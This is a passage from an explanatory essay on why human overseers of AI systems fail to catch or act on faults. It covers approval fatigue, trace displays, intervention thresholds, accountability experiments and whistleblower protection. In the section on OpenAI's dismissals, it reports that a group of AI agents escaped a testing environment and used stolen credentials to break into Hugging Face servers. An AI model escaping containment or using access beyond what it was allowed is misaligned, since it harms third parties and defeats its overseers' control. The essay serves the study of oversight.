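If passive processing is the cause, the remedy is to leave people some of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined this idea of intermediate automation by testing several ways of dividing a control task between 30 people and a computer. Awareness tended to be higher when the computer did more, which does not fit the theory neatly. Other experiments have found a loss of awareness or no change. A computer that takes over tedious steps can free a person to attend to the whole situation, so the effect probably depends on which part of the task it takes. The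 risk of losing awareness seems greatest when automation moves from analysing information to choosing the action.

### Why a more reliable system can have a worse overseer

Because of these mechanisms, making a system more reliable may lead its overseer to catch a smaller share of the faults that remain.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a warning sign, such as an odd line in an agent's log, appears in 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones. An overseer always notices the sign but intervenes only if a fault is then more likely than not. The table compares a system that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time.

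| In 1,000 outputs | Wrong in 10% of cases | Wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Faulty outputs with the warning sign | 80 | 8 |
| Sound outputs with the warning sign | 45 | about 50 |
| Chance that an output with the sign is faulty | 64% | 14% |
| Faults the overseer catches | 80 | 0 |
| Faults that get through | 20 | 10 |

The overseer's eyesight, knowledge and intervention threshold are the same in both columns. The sign is now weaker evidence of a problem because most of the outputs that show it are sound.

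People also look less when there is less to find. If a proper check takes two minutes, even an overseer who never misses a fault finds one only about every 20 minutes with the first system, and less than once every three hours with the second. Someone who skips the checks on the second system is right 99 times in 100 and gets no feedback that skipping is a mistake. After a few weeks they may stop seeing the warning sign at all, so that a level 2 judgment about weak evidence becomes a level 1 failure to perceive.

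A more reliable system can be safer even if its overseer catches no faults. In the last row of the table, only 10 faults get through instead of 20. The organisation is worse off only in certain circumstances, such as when the remaining faults are the serious ones or when managers have given the system riskier work because a person was watching it. The rule in the example also works poorly where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. For instance, a 14% chance that a command will erase a customer database is reason enough to refuse it.

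Reliability (how often a system is right) differs from degree of automation (how much of the task it does), but both involve a similar trade-off. Slides on a NASA site argue that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. People tend to automate most where the system is most reliable, so the two trade-offs often occur together.

### What 1,053 testers approved

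Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct test of how well people review an agent's commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it could do no damage.

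The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, and chance could shift that figure by about two percentage points either way. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, an AI model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

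The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester encountered only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at early and late stages. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to plant the command or how many testers encountered it at each stage. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have included more people who had clicked quickly from the start. Randomizing when the command appears, or planting several in each session, could separate fatigue from differences between people.

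The overall 13.6% is also hard to apply to ordinary work, where the figure could be higher or lower. Testers in a borrowed environment have no files to lose and might reasonably think that nothing there matters, so they have less reason to read than a developer whose own database is at stake. But the testers also knew that someone was judging their work, which should have made them more careful than a developer working alone.

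Anthropic reports how often the testers refused dangerous commands but not how often they refused harmless ones, so it is unclear whether they recognised danger or refused at random. In real use, Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so they could partly tell the two apart but had a very high threshold for refusing.

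The result also doesn't show which element of oversight capability was missing. Some testers may not have read the command, some may have read it without understanding what it would do, and others may have understood it and not cared. Only the first two groups would have lacked situation awareness, and the second may have lacked it because they didn't have the skill to understand the command.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with the classifier by default, so it had an interest in a low figure for people and a high one for the classifier. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, ideally with people working on their own projects. But it seems unlikely that bias alone could turn a good performance into 13.6%. Anthropic also conceded in an earlier article that the classifier is "arguably a regression"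 for someone who carefully reviews every action.

In Anthropic's usage data, people working on their own projects approve 97% of permission prompts (the earlier article reported 93%). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are probably routine, as the company acknowledges, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The comparison with plans is more revealing, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

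A plan comes once, before the work starts. It is written in ordinary language at the level of the user's own goal and takes little effort to change. A single command comes in the middle of something else, and to understand it a person needs to recall the plan, the previous steps and the state of the files. Most users can therefore make the level 2 judgment needed to assess a plan, but many would have to stop and investigate before they could assess a command.

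However, the 39% is not evidence that people are better at catching faults in plans, because they may reject a sound plan after thinking of something better or realising from the written plan what they wanted. A person who has corrected a plan may also feel entitled to approve the commands that follow without checking them, even though the agent can depart from the plan in those commands.

Many users have stopped looking at commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking, and most of these rules allowed almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off, so the user had no prompt to read.

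### Traces, summaries and better-timed questions

The NASA slides propose addressing the problems of high automation by making the system more transparent, so that people stay aware of what it is doing. Most agents already provide a trace, a running record of their steps with explanations and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether such records help people find errors, with discouraging results.

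In their first study, with the aquarium and the pizza, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They found the trace wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Many checked only the final result, or looked further only when something in it seemed odd. Most wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work, which is a sensible way to use an agent but makes it easy to lose track of what it is doing.

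The researchers then built three shorter summaries by hand and gave them to 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. The second was a short text that linked each claim to a screenshot. The third, which they called a specification, listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants had to decide whether finished answers were correct.

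| Summary | Faulty answers judged correctly | Sound answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations support the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart shows that process but leaves out the details where it went wrong. The list of assumptions, by contrast, showed participants choices they would not have thought to question. Several participants still complained that the specification took facts out of context, and they went back to the full trace more often to find out what had happened.

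In the final study, the interface linked the requirements and assumptions to the trace, so clicking an item led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the linked interface and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48.

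In the published averages, the small gain of two came entirely from sound answers that participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace (false alarms, in signal detection terms). They caught no more faulty answers (hits) with the new interface, accepting 11 of the 24 in both conditions.

When participants recognised a faulty answer, they did so faster with the new interface (230 seconds against 271), but the study was too small to rule out chance. More worryingly, participants who accepted a faulty answer were more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, against 3.6 with the ordinary trace. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements raised people's confidence. They had ticked every requirement recorded as met in the agent's trace, even if the trace was wrong, as a real system might do, so the ticks were not an independent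 check of the agent's work.

The 12 participants were technology workers who could open a browser, and in many cases they did the task themselves. That may have hidden a benefit of the interface, since some said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life. Even though they tried hard and had five minutes for each answer, they accepted nearly half of the faulty ones.

Part of the problem is that a trace records only what the agent did. Participants also wanted to know what it had failed to find, which sources it had ignored and which options it had passed over. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. A display could show some of this, for example by marking a requirement as "not found" instead of leaving it out. The new interface did this, but people still missed 11 faults, so such marking is at best a partial solution.

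Another approach is to interrupt people less often and at better moments. Participants in the first study liked it when the agent asked about something they had left open, and half of them wanted more such questions. Two preferred several questions in one interruption. When the agent called them back to approve an action, some wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or refusing. Those who had to review a changed plan wanted to see what had changed. In the aquarium task, the agent could have sent a single early message, while the user was still thinking about the trip, to ask whether the family lived in Washington and on which days they would visit.

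Questions of this kind keep the person involved in choosing, which fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation of why awareness fades. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose interfaces that add friction at strategic points and help users regain awareness after time away. There is little evidence yet that such designs catch more errors, and only two people wanted combined questions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research by He and colleagues in which involving users in an agent's planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Many decisions also come up only once the work is under way, such as when the agent finds that a price is missing, and turning each one into a question would bring back approval fatigue.

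### Freezing the task to find out what people know

An overseer's decision does not prove whether they understood the situation, because they may have guessed correctly, or understood it and still chosen wrongly. Endsley therefore developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure awareness directly.

The researcher first works out what a person needs to know at each level to do the job. The person then carries out the task in a simulator, which the researcher freezes at random moments. Each time, the researcher blanks the screens and asks a few quick questions about the situation at that moment, then compares the answers with the simulator's record. For a developer overseeing a coding agent, the questions might look like this.

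| Level | Question during the freeze | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which files has the agent changed since your last approval? | The developer did not see the changes, or the display buried them |
| Understanding | Is the agent connected to the test database or the real one? | The developer saw the name but did not grasp what it meant |
| Projection | If you approve the next command, what will be different afterwards? | The developer cannot foresee the effect in time to prevent it |

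The random timing makes it harder to prepare, and the blank screens stop people from looking up the answer. The method also avoids asking people how aware they feel. Questionnaires that ask this are easier to run, but they measure something close to confidence, and in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, confidence rose among people who were wrong.

SAGAT has weaknesses too. A question about the database may prompt people to watch it for the rest of the session, which makes them seem more aware than they would normally be. Because the screens are blank during the questions, the method also tests memory. A developer who can't name the changed files but knows where to find the list in two seconds may be well prepared. Air traffic controllers can take the test only in a simulator, because real traffic can't be paused. The test is easier to run with an AI agent, which can be paused for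 as long as the questions take.

A freeze could also settle a question Anthropic's experiment left open, which is whether the testers who approved the planted command understood it. The researchers could blank the screen immediately after a tester approved the command and ask what it would have done. If most testers didn't know, the remedy would be better displays, fewer prompts or training. If most answered correctly, they had approved the command despite understanding it.

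## Willingness: risk tolerance, perceived responsibility and the personal cost of acting

An overseer can see what is going wrong, have the power to stop it and still do nothing. Suppose the hospital's clinical lead comes in on a Saturday and finds that the CT tool has missed three obvious bleeds since Friday's software update. The lead is allowed to suspend the tool, has the password and has practised the shutdown. But without the tool the evening shift's work will take twice as long, the medical director dislikes weekend calls, and the vendor will probably fix the fault on Monday. So the lead tells the two radiologists on duty to be careful and leaves the tool running.

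Willingness has two parts, the willingness to make the effort to check for faults and the willingness to act despite the personal cost of intervening and the risk of being wrong. The lead checked but would not act. A radiologist who corrects every error they see, but no longer looks closely at scans that the tool marks as normal, is willing to act but less willing to check.

The lead's inaction would look the same if it had a different cause. If the password had expired, the lead would lack authority. If the lead had decided to suspend the tool but was too exhausted after a double shift to follow through, the problem would be self-control. To tell these apart, an investigator could ask whether the lead would have suspended the tool at once if a colleague had offered to make the phone call and cover the extra work. If so, the lead lacked only willingness.

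Fear of punishment is harder to classify. Protection from reprisal is part of authority, but how much punishment the lead expects and will accept is part of willingness. If a lead expects trouble from a director who would in fact be grateful for the intervention, the director needs to tell them so, and a new policy may not help.

### How strong a suspicion has to be

Decision theory gives a formula for where to set the intervention threshold. Let p be the probability of a fault, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the overseer intervenes, there is a probability of 1 − p that the system was sound, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If the overseer does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Intervening is the cheaper choice when

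p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose the hospital rates the harm of an unnecessary day without the tool at 1 and the harm of a day with a faulty tool at 50. Suspending the tool is then the better choice whenever the probability of a fault is above 1 ÷ (1 + 50), or about 2%. The hospital should therefore want the lead to suspend the tool even when it is very probably fine.

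The lead's personal losses differ from the hospital's. An unnecessary suspension annoys colleagues and looks like panic, which the lead counts as a loss of 5. If the lead leaves a faulty tool running, most of the blame will fall on the vendor, so a miss is also a loss of 5. The lead's threshold for suspending the tool is therefore 5 ÷ (5 + 5), or 50%. If the probability of a fault is between 2% and 50%, the lead is better off leaving the tool on, even though the hospital would be better off with it switched off.

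The lead personally risks little from a miss, mainly because misses are hard to trace. If the penalty for a traced miss is 50 but only one miss in ten is traced, the expected penalty is 5. By contrast, everyone notices an unnecessary suspension the same day.

The same reasoning applies to single outputs. Imagine 1,000 outputs, of which 900 have a 1% chance of being faulty, 80 have a 20% chance and 20 have a 75% chance. On average, 40 of the 1,000 are faulty. The table shows what happens under each threshold, using the hospital's costs of 1 and 50.

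| Threshold | Outputs rejected | Faults caught | False alarms | Faults missed | Cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 31 | 69 | 9 | 519 |
| 50% | 20 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 1,255 |

The overseer with the lower threshold for intervening cost the hospital less than half as much as the other, despite being wrong more than twice as often as right. The overseer with the higher threshold was more accurate, with 15 of 20 interventions correct.

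So far the formula assumes that a correct intervention costs the overseer nothing. It therefore can't explain the lead on that Saturday, who was almost certain of the fault. Even correct interventions have costs, such as paperwork or an awkward phone call. If c is the total of these costs, the threshold becomes (F + c) ÷ (F + M). If c is larger than M, the threshold exceeds 100%, and no evidence is strong enough to make the overseer act.

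| Overseer's situation | F | M | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private costs as above | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Every intervention requires paperwork | 5 | 5 | 2 | 70% |
| Every intervention costs more than a miss | 5 | 5 | 6 | Never intervenes |
| Managers penalise misses ten times as heavily | 5 | 50 | 0 | 9% |
| Managers almost stop penalising false alarms | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 2% |

The numbers are invented, and overseers don't make such calculations, but the formula shows whether each incentive raises or lowers the threshold. It also shows that the threshold depends on the ratio between the harm to the overseer from a false alarm and from a miss. If false alarms do an overseer little harm, the overseer can have the same threshold as the hospital without a heavier penalty for misses.

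Suppose an output has a 1% chance of a fault, and a check would certainly reveal it. The check prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 50, or 0.5, for the hospital, but only 0.01 × 5, or 0.05, for the overseer. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 0.2, the hospital benefits from the check but the overseer has a reason to skip it.

Many overseers do better than this because they care about the patients. Someone who feels responsible counts part of the harm to others as a loss of their own, which raises M. Organisations therefore often try to improve oversight by reminding people that they are responsible. This works only if the reminders make people feel responsible and the feeling changes what they do.

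### What makes people feel responsible

A decision aid can make its users feel less responsible. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if computer systems reduce their users' sense of moral agency.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this feeling depends on the number of choices a person has. They showed 274 people recruited online ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each video the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

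In the first nine situations, the correct action was always available. In the last one, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt, from 1 to 7. Those with one option felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six options. They also felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups.

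Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove unsuitable options without making people feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice remains. This conclusion is of limited use for safety, because in their task restricting options significantly improved decisions only for the group with a single option, who had no choice to make.

The last situation also suggests that the appearance of choice may be enough to make people feel more responsible. Nobody could have prevented that crash, so on Sterz and colleagues' account nobody was responsible for it. Yet people with several options, who didn't know that all of them would fail, felt more responsible than people with only one. An organisation could exploit this by giving overseers options that don't work, and the overseers might then blame themselves for harm they could not prevent. Faas and colleagues warn designers against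 such pseudo-choices.

The experiment measured how responsible participants felt but did not test whether those who felt more responsible checked more carefully or intervened sooner. Participants were novices flying an imaginary drone, and they rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone.

### Does holding people accountable make them check?

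The classic experiments on accountability used simulated flight tasks. In one such task, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students tracked a target and watched a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. Even so, they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, they followed it in an average of 3.92 of six cases. Reading a gauge took little skill, so extra effort could help a lot.

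Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then found that people made fewer such errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports consistent results from an experiment with 52 students on a simulated combat task. Students made more identification errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

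In *Automation bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to do both. Imposing accountability may also have had little effect because the pilots already felt strongly accountable.

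More recently, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested the effect of simply telling people that they are responsible. They asked 93 people, 90% of them students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The researchers had planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the overall ratings.

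One group received only basic instructions. The researchers warned a second group that similar systems make errors and that checking was therefore essential. They told a third group that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would later have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Group | "I checked because I felt responsible" (1 to 5) | Detail pages opened, first task | Correct applicants out of 5, first task |
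|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions (28 people) | 2.64 | 8.3 | 4.10 |
| Warned about errors (33 people) | 2.70 | 15.2 | 4.39 |
| Told they were responsible (32 people) | 3.50 | 10.5 | 4.16 |

People in the third group were more likely to say that they had checked because they felt responsible, but according to the computer's records they did not check significantly more. The warning about errors worked better. People who received it opened nearly twice as many detail pages as the basic group in the first task and looked more closely at the applicants' chatbot interviews in the second.

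The groups were too small to rule out a real effect of responsibility. In the first task, the third group opened 2.15 more detail pages on average than the basic group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. That range includes the effect of the warning, which was 6.9 pages. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that people in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so the basic group may have felt responsible as well.

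Neither message significantly improved the choices. Average scores were above four out of five, so there was little room for improvement. Across all participants, those who opened more detail pages chose better applicants, which suggests that checking was useful. People who had received the warning rated their own decisions more highly than the basic group did, although they had not chosen significantly better.

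A warning about errors may work because people who think the dashboard is often wrong expect to find something when they check it. Telling people only that they are responsible doesn't help them see where checking would be useful. This suggests that employers should put the system's known error rate in the instructions, alongside the paragraph about legal duties.

### When more accountability makes oversight worse

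When overseers bear too few of the consequences of a miss, the experiments with students suggest that making them bear more helps up to a point. But greater accountability does not reliably lead people to intervene at the right threshold, and it can make them either more or less willing to intervene.

Suppose managers punish misses so severely that the overseer's penalty is 500 for each miss and 1 for each false alarm. The overseer's threshold for rejecting an output then falls to a 0.2% chance of a fault. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the overseer now rejects every one, catching all 40 faults but also overturning 960 sound results. The hospital loses 960, which is nearly twice as much as with the best threshold but less than with the overseer who waited for 50% certainty. A hospital that fears misses above all might therefore accept some needless overrides, but it would have no reason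 to keep an AI tool if a person rejects every output.

Accountability can also lead overseers to agree with the system to protect themselves. If they accept a faulty output, they can say that the system recommended it, but if they wrongly overrule the system, they have only their own judgment to point to. If the personal penalty is 20 for wrongly overruling the system and 5 for wrongly agreeing with it, an overseer who wants to minimize their expected penalty would overrule it only if they thought it was more than 80% likely to be wrong (20 ÷ 25). Stricter inquiries after every incident could raise this threshold further if investigators accept agreement with the system as an excuse.

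Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla describe a similar limit in management in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. People who have to answer for their decisions often try harder and decide better, but they may also anticipate what a third party would prefer, which can make their decisions worse. For example, a caseworker who expects the auditor to trust the algorithm has a reason to agree with the algorithm whatever the file contains.

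One proposed solution is to hold people accountable for how they decide instead of for the result. Kupfer and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which people performed better when they were responsible for the decision process, but not when they were responsible for its outcome. They suggest this may be why their own message about responsibility failed. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because they had told the group that received the message to expect questions about its reasoning, which is a form of process accountability. It also doesn't fit well with a 2000 experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, in which people made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy, which is a result.

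Judging the process still has a practical advantage, because a hospital may never learn whether a particular override was right, but it can find out whether the radiologist opened the scan and compared it with earlier images. A radiologist who did both and was mistaken should face no penalty. Radiologists would then have less to fear from an honest false alarm, but could still be penalized for carelessness. People may learn to produce evidence of a process, such as by opening every image for two seconds, so reviewers would also need to look at some cases in depth.

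The hospital could use the same approach to make the clinical lead more willing to act. It could let the lead suspend the tool for a day without giving a reason, arrange extra staff in advance and have the director thank the lead even if the tool turns out to be sound. These steps lower F and c without threatening anyone, but they give nobody a stronger reason to look for faults, which depends more on what the work is like.

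### What makes oversight worth doing

Reviewing a system that is nearly always right can be dull, and the people who do it were often trained for more interesting work. In 2025 workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The researchers also asked what would help people stay motivated. In a second session, the participants built paper models of the screen they would want.

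Participants wanted to know exactly what their role and responsibilities were. They also wanted insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a chance to contribute something meaningful, and contact with other overseers and with the AI itself. Faas and colleagues linked these wishes to SMART, an existing model that describes good work by five features of a job, and derived twelve considerations for designing oversight screens.

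| Feature of the work | What it could mean for someone checking AI grading |
|---|---|
| Stimulating | The overseer spends time on difficult answers and not only on routine ones |
| Mastery | The overseer knows what the job requires and learns whether past corrections were right |
| Agency | The overseer decides which tests to check and in what order |
| Relational | The overseer can discuss a borderline answer with a colleague |
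| Tolerable | The number of tests fits the time available |

The illustrations in the right-hand column don't come from the workshops. Most of the features should make people more willing to check, but a few also affect willingness to act. For example, an overseer who has discussed a doubtful answer with a colleague takes less personal risk by changing the grade.

However, the work that overseers find motivating is not always the most effective oversight. One approach that participants liked was to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but the system's most serious errors may well be in long, badly written answers that people would rather not read. A manager who lets overseers choose their cases should therefore also require them to check a random sample.

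The workshops showed what people said they wanted after a short session. They did not measure whether a screen with these features leads anyone to check more or catch more errors, and they could not detect boredom that takes months to develop. A stronger test would give some overseers the redesigned work and others the usual work, then compare how many planted errors each group catches after six months.

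### Willing to override, but for whose benefit?

People may be willing to overrule a system and still not correct the faults that matter to the law. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on this, which comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The experiment recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant to hire or lend money to from each of 12 pairs.

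The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay money they had received. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants how the two AIs differed and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

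The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either blindly. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever one they had.

The recommendations still influenced the results. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italian applicants. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, and people's own preferences still affected their choices in all groups.

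These professionals were not generally reluctant to override the AI, so encouraging them to do it more often would not have helped. Their overrides weren't aimed at discrimination. If they had seen preventing it as their job, they should have rejected the generic AI's advice more often than the fair AI's. They had no financial reason to do so, because the experiment paid them for their applicants' performance and not for treating applicants equally. Many real employers similarly pay bonuses for filling posts quickly. In the formula, the private cost of missing a discriminatory recommendation was zero, except for those whose conscience objected.

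EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) followed its experiment on 1,411 people with interviews and small workshops with 13 of them, all volunteers. When fairness and their company's interests conflicted, these people put the company first. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The report's summary that professionals often prioritise company interests over fairness is based on these 13 volunteers, not on the full experiment.

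If loyalty to the employer is as strong as these interviews suggest, a company can also use it to improve oversight. A bank's guidelines could require loan officers to reject any recommendation that depends on nationality. An officer who does so then represents the employer's perspective and can point to the rule if the rejected applicant would have been profitable. But this works only where the company wants the fault corrected. When an employee thinks the company itself is making the mistake, loyalty discourages them from intervening.

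### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Escalating a concern is also a form of intervention, and a person can lose their job for it. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, but the two sides disagree about why.

OpenAI first told reporters that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). After the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the company could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

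*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the researchers' account and OpenAI's reply. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR and gave him no further details. He says talking to METR was his job.

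Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Someone with a sincere safety concern can still break a reasonable rule that protects a company's legitimate secrets. A company can also enforce such a rule selectively against people who cause trouble. An independent reviewer would need to see what the researchers shared, what the policies said and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same to decide between these explanations.

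The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right, because their willingness to speak depends on the personal consequences they expect. If OpenAI had said exactly which act broke which rule, a colleague could avoid that act and still talk frankly to an outside evaluator. Because the company was not more specific in public, a cautious colleague may decide to say less in general. The three researchers fear that communications about their dismissals have already weakened a culture of open disagreement. No published figures show whether OpenAI's staff now raise fewer concerns.

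Later that month, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model paused until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

### What whistleblower protection is known to change

Legal protection is supposed to reduce what people risk personally by speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how, in 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on it. Publicity protected him more than the law did, and an employee whose case gets no press coverage could not count on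 the same outcome.

Sayidali and colleagues argue for a whistleblower law specific to AI companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal. A researcher who reports that a new model may be unsafe to release could therefore have no protection, even if the report is accurate.

Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove that a dismissal was retaliation when the employer gives another reason. They describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Legal protection from retaliation does little to reduce the risk of speaking up if employees can rarely enforce it.

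A law's coverage also depends on its details. California passed an AI safety law with advertised whistleblower protections, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. An employee who reads only the headlines might speak up believing the law covers them, and find out afterwards that it doesn't.

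All of this concerns who has a legal claim after retaliation. No measurements yet show whether having such a claim makes people at AI companies more likely to report a danger. Counting reports before and after a new law would not be enough, because a company with few reports may have few problems or many employees who are afraid to report them. Researchers would also have to ask staff anonymously how often they had noticed something worrying and not reported it.

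## Coordination: when several people share the duty to intervene

When several people oversee an AI system, what each person does depends partly on what they expect the others to do. For example, an employee who notices a danger has less reason to risk reporting it if a colleague seems certain to do so. Coordination is how the overseers divide duties, pass on information and know who must act.

### Redundancy, division and layering

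Organisations share oversight in three basic ways. In redundancy, two people check the same thing, as when two radiologists each read every scan the CT tool has processed. In division, each person checks a part, so one radiologist might read the scans from the emergency department and another those from the wards. In layering, people watch at different levels, as the radiologist, the safety officer and the compliance officer do.

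Redundancy can lead to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act because others share it. Division can leave gaps between people's responsibilities. If a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward during the night, for example, the scan may end up on neither radiologist's list. With layering, warnings can fail to reach the person with the authority to act. For example, a radiologist might tell a senior colleague about a run of false flags, and the colleague might mention it in a monthly report that the clinical lead, who could suspend the tool, never opens.

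Most organisations mix these arrangements. In the air traffic control case documented by Gaube and colleagues, each controller handles one sector of airspace and passes aircraft on to the next, while supervisors look for conflicts across sectors and merge or split sectors to even out the workload. To avoid gaps, controllers are responsible for incidents at the boundary with a neighbouring sector as well as inside their own. But this makes two people responsible for the boundary, and each may expect the other to turn the aircraft. Gaube and colleagues also identify unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a way oversight could fail. Both are allowed to disable a malfunctioning system, so each may wait for the other to do it.

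### What a second reviewer adds on paper

Suppose one reviewer catches a share p of all faults. If a second reviewer is equally good and the two work independently, a fault gets through only when both miss it, which happens with probability (1 − p)². The pair therefore catches

1 − (1 − p)²

If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of faults, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and catch 84%. The table shows what happens if each is less careful because the other is there.

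| Each reviewer catches | The pair catches |
|---|---|
| 60% (neither relaxes) | 84% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 37% | 60% |
| 35% | 58% |

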